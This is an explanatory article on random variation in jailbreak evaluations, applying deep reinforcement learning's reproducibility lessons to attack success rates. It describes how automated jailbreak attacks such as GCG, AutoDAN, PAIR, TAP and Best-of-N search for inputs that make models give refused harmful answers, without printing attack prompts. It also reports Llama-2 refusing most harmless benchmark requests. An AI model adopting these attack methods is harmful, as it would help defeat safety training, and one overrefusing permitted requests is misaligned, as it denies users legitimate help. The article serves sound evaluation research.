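# Random variation in jailbreak results: what deep reinforcement learning's reproducibility problems teach adversarial safety evaluation

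## What are a random seed, a jailbreak and an attack success rate?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. Researchers test for this weakness by running automated attacks on a list of harmful requests and reporting the attack success rate, which is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded. Most of these attacks are random searches, so running the same program again may give a different rate. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning had found a similar problem some years earlier: many published gains were based on only a handful of random training runs. How far their experience applies to jailbreak tests depends on which parts of a test are random and how many of the requests each random choice affects.

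### Seeds, runs and intervals

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of a task, picks an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over thousands or millions of attempts, a learning rule makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. Researchers compare training methods by how well the trained agents score on a set of tasks, typically playing video games or controlling simulated robots. These scores depend partly on chance, because the network begins with random weights, the agent tries random actions to explore, and many games contain random events. The same code can therefore produce a good agent in one training run and a poor one in another.

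A random seed is the number that starts the formula a computer uses to generate random numbers. A run is one complete execution of a training procedure or an attack search. Changing the seed gives a different run of the same method, and nobody can know in advance which seed will do better.

A point estimate is a single number reported without any measure of its uncertainty. The usual measure of that uncertainty is the standard error, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) defines as the standard deviation of the estimate's sampling distribution. It describes how much the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment many times with fresh data. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated experiments, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. Many readers take it to mean that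 the true value has a 95% chance of lying in this particular range, which is a different claim and needs a different calculation. With large samples, the interval is usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

### The stages of a jailbreak test

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking as a search problem. Given a target model, a harmful goal and a judge, the attacker must find an input that makes the model give a response the judge accepts as meeting the goal. A tester sets one such problem for each goal on a list.

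The first stage is to choose the goals, which the field calls behaviors. Each behavior is one harmful request. Most papers take theirs from a few public sets:

- **AdvBench** comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They describe 500 harmful behaviors, while Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list the set at 520.
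- **HarmBench**, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 behaviors. Of these, 110 come with an image and 400 are text only. The text behaviors divide into 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 that arrive with a passage of background.
- **JailbreakBench** has 100 harmful behaviors and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. About half of the harmful ones are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and an earlier competition, so results on the three sets are not independent of each other.
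- **StrongREJECT** has 313 harmful requests.

A paper may use only some of the behaviors in the set it names. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested 159 of HarmBench's plain requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-behavior subset of AdvBench that leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 behaviors.

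Next the tester runs the attack on each behavior under an attack budget, a cap on queries, search steps, restarts or computation. Chance can enter again when the target model responds. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The software can always pick the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding or temperature zero, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. Most jailbreak research uses greedy decoding because it is repeatable. Beyer and colleagues object that deployed chatbots draw at random, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still give a harmful answer fairly often.

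A judge then decides whether each response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to look for, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. For JailbreakBench, three experts labeled 200 pairs of attack prompts and responses and agreed about 95% of the time. Chao and colleagues then added 100 harmless examples and compared six automated judges on all 300. The judge they adopted matched the reference labels on 90.7%. Results from automated judges therefore include some labeling error.

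The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested behaviors that an attack breaks. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, a behavior counts as broken if at least one response within the budget of tries passes the judge. An attack that gets one harmful answer in 90 tries therefore scores the same on that behavior as an attack that succeeds every time, so the budget is part of the ASR's definition. Hughes and colleagues got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 0.6% of behaviors when they asked once in plain words, on 41% when their attack had 100 tries and on 78% when it had 10,000.

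Mazeika and colleagues define ASR differently, as the share of an attack's test inputs for a given behavior that succeed, which is a rate per attempt. The two definitions agree when the attack submits one input per behavior but can give very different rates when it submits many. Beyer and colleagues ask authors to separate "single-trial" attacks, which search first and then test one finished input, from "many-trial" attacks, which keep testing responses until one passes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that cannot be meaningfully compared.

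### Where the attacks make random choices

The best-known automated attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced together with AdvBench. It adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request and improves the suffix step by step. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would change the output, to shortlist promising replacements for each position in the suffix. Testing the whole shortlist would take too much computation, so the program draws a random batch from it, measures each candidate exactly and keeps the best one. Because these batches are random and each step builds on the last, two runs can diverge early and finish with quite different suffixes. The method needs access to the model's internal weights, and a common configuration uses about 256,000 queries per behavior.

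AutoDAN (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a genetic search: it keeps a population of candidate prompts and breeds new ones from the better ones. Chance affects more of its steps. A language model writes the starting population by rephrasing a human-written prompt. The program then picks parents at random, with better odds for higher scores, swaps sentences between some pairs of parents and has the language model reword some of the offspring. The top few candidates pass to the next round unchanged, so the best score found so far is never lost, but the rest of the population depends on these random choices.

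Other attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, in which an attacker model proposes a prompt, receives the target's response and the judge's verdict, and tries again. The researchers ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for each behavior, each with at most three rounds, so each behavior took at most 90 queries. They set the attacker's temperature to 1 so that its proposals would vary, and the target's to 0, so almost all the randomness in their tests comes from what the attacker writes. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea into a method called TAP. The attacker's sampling is still random, but it writes several variations at each step, and an evaluator model discards the weak ones before they reach the target.

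Best-of-N, the attack of Hughes and colleagues, randomly changes the surface of a request, such as its capitalization, and submits each version until a judge rates a response harmful or the tries run out. It doesn't use the results of earlier tries to choose later ones, so it is barely a search. The target also samples its responses at temperature 1, so both the prompt and the response vary randomly on every attempt. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted prompts that had already worked, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful, which means that a prompt counted as a successful jailbreak in their results is often one that usually fails.

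### One search per behavior, or one for all of them

Each of these methods can run as a per-behavior attack, with a separate search for every request on the list. Some can also produce a universal attack, a single string that the attacker attaches to any request. In one GCG experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 behaviors and succeeded on 56%. In another, they optimized one suffix on 25 behaviors, and it succeeded on 84% of 100 others.

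Both figures are percentages of 100 behaviors, so they look alike in a results table. The 56% combines 100 searches, and an unlucky draw in one of them could spoil the result for one behavior. The 84% is a shared-run result, meaning that it comes from a single search, whose random draws affected all 100 tests. Zou and colleagues had some sense of this when they attacked commercial models, since they ran the optimization with two seeds and reported the better of the two resulting suffixes for each model.

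Papers on defenses basically compare the ASR with and without the defense, and lower is better. Mazeika and colleagues divide defenses into system-level ones, which add filters or other components around a model, and model-level ones, which change the model itself, usually by further training. In the JailbreakBench tests, GCG succeeded on 80% of behaviors against the open model Vicuna, but on only 4% when Vicuna was protected by SmoothLLM, a wrapper that queries the model with several perturbed copies of each prompt. That drop overstates the protection because the testers reused suffixes from the undefended model. As Chao and colleagues point out, such a test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the defense. With a model-level defense, all the reported results usually come from one training run of the defense, so they are also shared-run results, even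 if every attack is a per-behavior attack.

A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything, so a defense paper should report overrefusal too, the share of harmless requests that the model turns down. JailbreakBench includes 100 harmless behaviors for measuring this, and XSTest includes 250 safe requests that sound dangerous. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests even with no defense added.

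### How precise is one success rate?

Even if an attack involved no chance at all, its ASR would be uncertain, because the tester tried it on some harmful requests and not on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the reasoning explicit by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. What the tester wants is the success rate over that population. If the attack breaks a share p of n behaviors, the standard error is

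SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 behaviors. Then p is 0.5 and the standard error is √(0.25/150), or about 4.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points either way. Beyer and colleagues use an exact binomial method for the same case and get an interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. A reported rate of 50% on a test of this size is therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 42% or as high as 58%.

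The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of behaviors, so halving the width takes four times as many behaviors. The table shows the interval for an attack that succeeds on exactly half of its test set, calculated first with the simple formula and then with the Wilson method. The Wilson method calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate rather than from the observed rate.

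| Behaviors tested | Successes | Standard error (points) | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 2.5 | 45.1% to 54.9% | 45.1% to 54.9% |
| 150 | 75 | 4.1 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% |
| 50 | 25 | 7.1 | 36.1% to 63.9% | 36.6% to 63.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 15.8 | 19.0% to 81.0% | 23.7% to 76.3% |

At 50 behaviors the interval is about 27 points wide, and at 10 it is too wide to rule out much. The simple formula is also unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many jailbreak results lie. If an attack succeeds on 10 behaviors out of 10, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives an interval of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval for the same result is 72% to 100%, which is far more sensible after ten trials. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.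 They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests.

These intervals are probably still too narrow for most jailbreak sets. People wrote and selected the behaviors by hand, so they are not the random sample that the intervals assume. AdvBench also contains many near-identical requests. An attack tends to succeed on all of them or fail on all of them, so they provide less information than the same number of distinct requests would. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

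The binomial interval also leaves out variation from the attack's own random choices. For the universal suffix that succeeded on 84 of 100 behaviors, the Wilson interval is about 76% to 90%. That range estimates how often this one suffix would succeed on other requests of the same kind. With another seed, GCG could have found a suffix whose success rate is well outside that range.

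## How did deep reinforcement learning find that its progress claims were unreliable?

Rerunning a program with different random seeds directly shows how much its result depends on the seed. Deep reinforcement learning researchers began publishing such checks in 2017, first on simulated robots and later on Atari games. By 2021 the checks had grown from ten runs of one training method to thousands of runs of several methods, and they had cast doubt on many published rankings.

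### Ten runs of the same program

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) examined two training methods that many papers used as baselines, the established methods that a new one should beat. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits how much each update can change the agent's behavior. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) learns from a stored memory of past experience. The agents controlled two bodies in a physics simulator: Half-Cheetah, a runner with fairly stable dynamics, and Hopper, which falls over easily.

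The researchers tuned TRPO's settings and then trained it ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group, as a paper with five runs would. On Half-Cheetah, the two average learning curves (score against training time) were so far apart that a reader would have thought they came from different algorithms. A t-test gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups come from the same distribution. On Hopper, the gap was not significant (p = 0.18).

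The picture deserves more weight than the p-value. Both groups came from the same distribution, so a valid test would give a value this low in about two splits out of a thousand, and Islam and colleagues report only one split. They also ran the test along whole learning curves, which probably overstates the evidence because neighboring points on a curve come from the same agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives the better-known account of the experiment. It reports exactly the same test result, and the two papers share three authors, so the demonstration seems to rest on one set of ten runs.

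A year later, *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) independently made a similar comparison, using two sets of runs of the same DDPG implementation on Half-Cheetah, with five seeds each. The paper initially presented them as two algorithms, "Algo1" and "Algo2". A t-test found a significant difference between them (p = 0.031), and so did a bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs.

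They then measured how often two groups of runs of the same algorithm appear to differ. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs and tested for a difference between them. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference 5% of the time. With groups of five, the t-test did so slightly more often, and the bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. So these tests usually don't mistake two groups of five runs of the same algorithm for different algorithms. But few papers at the time ran any significance test, and when researchers only compare averages, one group comes out ahead in every comparison, even if both used the same algorithm.

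### Code, settings and tasks

Henderson and colleagues studied much more than the effect of the random seed. They tested four methods: TRPO, DDPG, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and ACKTR. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) misreports this list, leaving out ACKTR and adding TD3 and SAC, which were not in the experiments.

One experiment compared public implementations of the same method, all using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table shows the average final score, plus or minus its standard error, over five seeds.

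| Method | Codebase | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 1,939 ± 140 | 2,674 ± 227 |
| TRPO | rllab | 834 ± 317 | 1,303 ± 89 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 205 ± 256 | 2,828 ± 70 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 4,198 ± 606 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 2,771 ± 535 | 593 ± 155 |
| DDPG | rllab | 1,573 ± 385 | 749 ± 271 |

A researcher who wanted to beat TRPO on Half-Cheetah could face a baseline score of 1,939 or 205, depending on whose code they downloaded. Choosing one good codebase would not have solved the problem, because the one with the worst TRPO score on Half-Cheetah had the best on Hopper. The comparison is imperfect because Henderson and colleagues used larger batches of data with two of the TRPO codebases, and the rllab version estimated future reward with a linear function while the others used a neural network. But papers often left out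 such details, so readers would have seen only the name TRPO.

Ordinary settings, such as network size, mattered about as much. PPO averaged 2,201 on Half-Cheetah with layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. By contrast, Islam and colleagues had found that TRPO and DDPG both did best on Half-Cheetah with the larger network. Two papers that used these methods as baselines had run them with a smaller network. A researcher who tunes a new method carefully and leaves the baseline on poor settings can report a large gain that comes mainly from the tuning.

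The ranking of methods could also change with the task. DDPG had the highest average of the four methods on Half-Cheetah and the lowest on Hopper. On Swimmer, an agent can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a rising score doesn't always mean the agent has learned to swim. Five seeds were often too few to rank the methods even on a single task. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, ACKTR averaged 44% more than DDPG, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

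### More seeds, and more games per agent

Most groups didn't have the computing power for many more than five runs. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) did, because the method in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* needed very little computation. It tries random changes to a linear controller, with no neural network, and moves toward the ones that score well. On the most complex of their six simulated-robot tasks, a run took a median of 21 minutes on one 48-processor machine.

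The researchers first evaluated their method on three seeds, which they called widely accepted practice, and the results compared well with published deep learning methods. They then ran 100 new seeds on each task with the same settings. The method found a good controller about 70% of the time on five tasks, but only 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some of the failed runs were slow, while others had settled on a poor solution. On the humanoid task, the slow runs produced figures that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

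The Walker2d result also suggests that tuning can make a method look more reliable than it is. In the three-seed evaluation, the method reached the target score after 24,000 attempts on average, so all three runs presumably reached it. If only 20% of seeds succeed, three randomly chosen seeds will all succeed less than 1% of the time. Mania and colleagues had chosen the settings by how well they worked on those same three seeds, so they had probably found settings that happened to suit those seeds. Their method isn't deep reinforcement learning, but the same thing could easily happen there, because neural-network methods usually have more settings to tune.

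Colas and colleagues asked how many seeds a fair comparison needs. They compared two variants of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the variants averaged 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations between runs of 1,341 and 990. The gap of 1,382 had a standard error of about 745 and was not significant in a t-test. The researchers calculated that if the true gap were 1,382, a test with five seeds per variant would miss it 51% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Studies with few seeds can therefore miss real improvements as well as report false ones, and if a lab drops an idea after five unlucky runs, nobody else can find the error because it was never published.

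The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on how much the runs vary, so ten is not a general rule. Five pilot runs estimate that variation poorly. In one simulated example, a comparison needed 17 seeds per method, but a researcher whose pilot had underestimated the variation would have planned for seven. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most papers of the period used for their final results.

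All these studies gave each trained agent one score, usually an average. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) examined the individual scores behind such averages. They trained agents with three methods on five Atari games, using ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play its game 100 times. Even after training, a single agent's scores often varied widely. In Breakout, agents trained with PPO produced scores across nearly the whole range possible on the first level. In Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with the A2C method formed two clusters, and the overall mean of 2,425 fell between them, at a value the agents rarely achieved.

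A reinforcement learning score depends on chance in training, which can produce different agents, and chance in evaluation, where the same agent can score differently from game to game. Playing more games reduces only the variation from evaluation, but it takes much less compute than training again. Clary and colleagues warn about choosing among trained agents by their highest score. This favors agents with erratic scores over agents that are better on average, and the winning score will probably be too high to repeat.

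### 100 runs on each of 26 games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of these audits. It concerns Atari 100k, a benchmark that tests how well an agent learns 26 games from two to three hours of play each. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, average the runs for each game, and report the median across the 26 games. Most papers had used three or five runs per game, and a few had used 10 or 20.

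Agarwal and colleagues trained five influential algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game, enough runs to approximate the true distribution of results. They then simulated a typical paper by drawing a few runs at random for each game and calculating the median that paper would have reported. Repeating this 100,000 times showed how much the median depended on which runs were drawn.

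An algorithm's reported median score depended heavily on luck. The distributions of possible medians were wide and overlapped between algorithms, and several published medians were far from the value expected from the full set of runs. OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the larger set of runs suggested that DER may be better. With five runs per game, the 95% interval for SPR's advantage over DrQ went from −0.09 to +0.18, so repeating the comparison could easily have reversed their order.

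The medians were also biased, and repeating a small experiment would not have removed the bias. Each game's average contains some error, and with few runs the errors change which games fall in the middle of the ranking. If scores are unevenly spread, these changes don't cancel out, so the expected median with five runs differs from the median with 100. For SPR the difference was 0.03 points, more than a third of its 0.08-point average advantage over a version of DrQ tested with standard settings. The size and direction of the bias varied with the algorithm. A comparison between one paper's five runs and another paper's 20 could therefore be biased as well as noisy.

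Agarwal and colleagues estimated that comparing medians on this benchmark requires 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using the median, they needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement reliably and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. Even when they left the copy's scores unaltered, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, required far fewer runs.

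Some of the reported gains came from how papers chose which score to report. The CURL paper evaluated each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score, but compared it with an end-of-training score for DER, an older algorithm. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's rule to DER, DER's score rose far above the one reported for CURL. The SUNRISE paper tried eight configurations of its algorithm on each game and kept the best for that game. To imitate this, Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect and took the best of eight "configurations". That alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent improvement.

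They then reanalyzed results on other benchmarks, mostly using runs that the original researchers supplied. On six robot-control tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On the full-length Atari benchmark, the intervals for M-IQN overlapped heavily with those for Rainbow, an earlier method that M-IQN had reportedly surpassed. On Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests whether agents can handle new levels, several claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely, and one was 40% to 50% likely.

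The Procgen percentages estimate how often a run of the new method would outscore a run of the old one on a randomly chosen game, so two equally good methods would score 50%. A method at 60% may well be better on average, and with enough runs a researcher could establish that beyond reasonable doubt, but the old method would still win two comparisons in five. The audit also found that some of the progress was real. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it.

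### Why the errors lasted

The most obvious reason for using so few runs was the computing time they required. Agarwal and colleagues trace the habit of using five runs or fewer to the years after 2015, when the field moved to the Atari benchmark. Five full-length runs on each of its 50 or more games take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. Their study used a shorter version of the benchmark, and its 18,200 runs still took between 2,400 and 3,600 processor-days. A university group that did the same for one new idea would have had few resources left for other research.

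Researchers could also choose which runs to show. Of seven well-known papers that Henderson and colleagues examined, most used three to five trials, and two reported only their top runs, in one case the best two or three. Islam and colleagues found public code that searched for the best random seed. Such selection need not be dishonest. A team that keeps adjusting a method until it works on the same few seeds has selected a favorable result without discarding a run, as happened to Mania and colleagues on Walker2d.

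Some researchers proposed fixing the random seeds so that others could reproduce a result exactly. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by running DER 100 times, then another 100 times with the same seeds. Scores from the matching pairs were only weakly correlated, because graphics processors don't always carry out operations in the same order. Even an exact copy would have repeated any luck in the original result, without showing how the method performs on other seeds.

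Incentives also discouraged change. More careful statistics generally lead to weaker claims, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, and a researcher who reports a wide interval may lose out to one who reports a more impressive number. They suggested that conferences and reviewers demand better evaluation, and pointed to the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, which asks authors whether they report error bars. Without such requirements, the errors also affect later research, because groups build on the method that appears best and abandon others that may have been better.

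### Has practice improved?

The advice has become easier to find. Agarwal and colleagues released all their individual runs and a software library for their statistical methods. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a confidence interval around a mean describes how well the researcher knows the mean, and that it can be narrow even when individual agents behave very differently. Many papers miss this distinction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on experimental methodology that covers seed analysis and confidence intervals.

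Some recent papers follow this advice. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains each variant with the same 50 seeds and calculates intervals from the paired differences. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, uses a simulator fast enough to train every baseline with 20 seeds. The 95% interval for a final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, however, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow interval from three runs can be misleading. Results also remain sensitive to settings. Changing one number in PPO's update rule raised the reward of three methods on a CRAX task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a rival.

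These are examples of good work, so they are weak evidence about the average paper. There doesn't seem to be a recent count of runs per paper to compare with the one from 2017, so it's hard to tell whether the typical study has improved. The most informative recent audit covers a newer use of reinforcement learning, training language models to reason.

In that setting, a model writes out solutions to problems, and the training rewards the ones that reach the right answer. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that papers had tested such models under very different conditions. For example, some scores used one answer per question and others were averaged over 64. The researchers ran nine small models 20 times each on a common setup. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a single model's accuracy varied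 by up to 15 percentage points from seed to seed. Each correct answer is worth 3.3 points, so a model that gets three more right by chance gains ten points.

Several of the models were made by further training the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them, the models' scores fell entirely within the range that the starting model produced across seeds. They found larger gains from reinforcement learning on a different starting model, Qwen2.5 Math. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small. Differences in hardware also changed the same model's AIME'24 score by up to 8% between computing clusters.

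The seeds in that study controlled how a finished model sampled its answers, so in Clary and colleagues' terms the study measured chance in evaluation. It does not show whether a second training run would have produced an equally good model. It also covers small models from early 2025, and training methods have changed a lot since then. But the mistake it describes, ranking methods by a single score on a few dozen questions, closely resembles the one that Agarwal and colleagues had documented four years earlier.

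*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between seeds. At that level, establishing a five-point gain takes 16 seeds for each of the two methods, a three-point gain takes 44, and a two-point gain takes about 99. According to the guide, many published gains are around two points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds. Most of the team's own two-point gains also failed this test before the team did the calculation. These figures depend on that one team's measured variation, and a more stable training setup would need fewer seeds. Because the required number grows with the square of the standard deviation, halving the deviation would cut 99 seeds to about 25.

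Some uncertainty remains however many seeds are used. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) audits a claim that agents with a memory do better on a set of grid-world puzzles, and it separates the variation due to seeds from the variation due to test maps and evaluation noise. With one evaluation per run, which the paper describes as common practice, and a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent has learned the task, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs would require 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would require 369. The audit used 64 test maps to estimate how agents would do on new maps. For the agents without memory, the choice of maps alone contributed more than five points of uncertainty, so no number of additional seeds could have reduced the total uncertainty to five points.

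## When does chance in an attack test behave like chance in a training run?

Like the audit of grid-world agents, a jailbreak test has two sources of uncertainty: the attack's random choices and the tester's choice of harmful requests. How much the attack's random choices matter depends mainly on whether the attack searches separately for each request or reuses the result of one run for all of them.

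### A separate search for each behavior

For a per-behavior attack, p_i is the probability that a fresh run succeeds on behavior i. Because a run uses the full budget, p_i can be far higher than the chance that a single try succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if 1% of a model's responses to a request are harmful, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response.

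The ASR estimates the true success rate m, which is the average of p_i over all the behaviors the tester could have drawn. Suppose the tester draws n behaviors and runs the attack S times on each.

One run on behavior i gives a 1 (broken) with probability p_i and a 0 (not broken) otherwise, so the variance of the result is p_i(1 − p_i). The variance is zero if the attack always succeeds or always fails, and is highest, at 0.25, if it succeeds half the time. Averaging S independent runs divides the variance by S.

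The behaviors also differ in difficulty, which adds the variance of the p_i themselves. The law of total variance says that these two parts add up: the total equals the variance between behaviors plus the average variance within a behavior. Miller applies the same law to ordinary language-model tests. Because the ASR averages n independent behaviors, its variance is the total for one behavior divided by n:

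Var(ASR) = ( Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/S ) / n,

where E means the average over behaviors. A little algebra makes this easier to use. Var(p_i) equals E[p_i²] − m², and E[p_i(1 − p_i)] equals m − E[p_i²], so the two parts always add up to m(1 − m). If r is the fraction of that sum that comes from differences between behaviors, then

r = Var(p_i) / [m(1 − m)]

Var(ASR) = [m(1 − m)/n] × [r + (1 − r)/S].

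The fraction r is also the correlation between two runs' results across behaviors. Two independent runs both break behavior i with probability p_i², so the covariance of their results is E[p_i²] − m², which is Var(p_i). Each result has variance m(1 − m), and dividing the covariance by this variance gives r. It ranges from 0, where all behaviors are equally hard and chance in the search alone determines which ones break, to 1, where every run breaks the same behaviors.

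With one run per behavior, the second bracket equals 1 for any r, and the formula reduces to the ordinary binomial variance, m(1 − m)/n. The usual binomial interval therefore already includes chance variation in the search for a per-behavior attack, but it omits that variation when one run is used for every behavior, as with the universal suffix that Zou and colleagues tested on 100 behaviors.

It also follows that fixing the seed doesn't make a single-run ASR a more precise estimate of m. It removes the search noise from repeats but turns that noise into a permanent difference between behaviors. Miller makes the same point about sampling temperature. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variance within questions from 1/6 to 0 but raises the variance between them from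 1/12 to 1/4, so the total remains 1/4.

### A worked example

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, supply realistic values: a genetic search on 100 behaviors with m = 0.74 and r = 0.62. Then m(1 − m)/n is 0.1924/100, or 0.001924. Differences between behaviors account for 62% of this variance and the search for 38%. Taking square roots gives standard deviations, here in percentage points:

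| Runs per behavior | From the search | From the choice of behaviors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The columns don't sum to the total because they show standard deviations, and only variances add. Tripling the computation reduces the total from 4.4 points to only 3.8, and even unlimited runs would leave 3.5. Spending the same computation on new behaviors would usually help more.

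Repeated runs are more worthwhile when r is lower. For Miller's evenly spread questions, r is one third. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance by a third, four answers cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. When r is 0.62, repeats can cut the variance by at most 38%.

### The same behaviors or new ones

The standard deviation a paper should report depends on its claim. The search part alone, 2.7 points in the example, is enough to judge whether another lab would get a similar number from the same attack on the same 100 behaviors. A paper claiming that the attack breaks about 74% of harmful requests of this kind should report the full 4.4 points.

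Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. He accepts counting only prediction noise when the questions themselves are the goal, as in a driving test with a published list of questions or a set of important open problems. He considers this a mistake for most tests, because people want to know about an ability rather than performance on one list. Jailbreak tests mostly seem to need both kinds of noise, since an attacker isn't restricted to the requests in HarmBench. Generalizing beyond a benchmark's list also requires specifying which requests count. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify a distribution of harmful requests, the success criterion and the conditions of the attack before comparing rates.

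For a fixed list of behaviors, the search noise has an upper limit that can be calculated without repeated runs. With one run per behavior, the variance of the ASR is the sum of the p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n². Each term is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5/√n. That is 3.5 percentage points with 200 behaviors, 5 with 100, 7 with 50 and 16 with 10. The limit applies to any target and any budget, provided the searches are independent. An attack reaches it only if every behavior has a 50% chance of success. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.7 points, well below the limit of 5, because the search nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on many of the behaviors.

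When two labs each run the attack once on the same list, the difference between their results has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. In the example that is 3.8 points, so about 95% of such pairs would agree to within 7.5 points. Even at the maximum for 100 behaviors, the standard deviation of the difference is 7.1 points, so a 20-point disagreement would be very unlikely to come from the seeds. The labs should look for something else that differed, such as the judge or the budget.

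Two runs are enough for a reasonable estimate of the search noise if the tester keeps the result for each behavior. In the example, two runs should disagree on about 15 of the 100 behaviors. Half of that disagreement rate, divided by the number of behaviors, estimates the search variance of one run. This gives 0.073/100, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points, as before. Comparing only the final rates of a few runs is far less accurate. In Wang's simulated case of 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of one based on the question-level results.

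### One run for all behaviors

Dividing by n in all these formulas requires the luck in the search for one behavior to be independent of the luck in the search for another. Wang notes that this holds for the seeds used to generate a model's answers, which can act separately on each question, but not for the seeds used to train the model. A training seed produces one model that answers every question.

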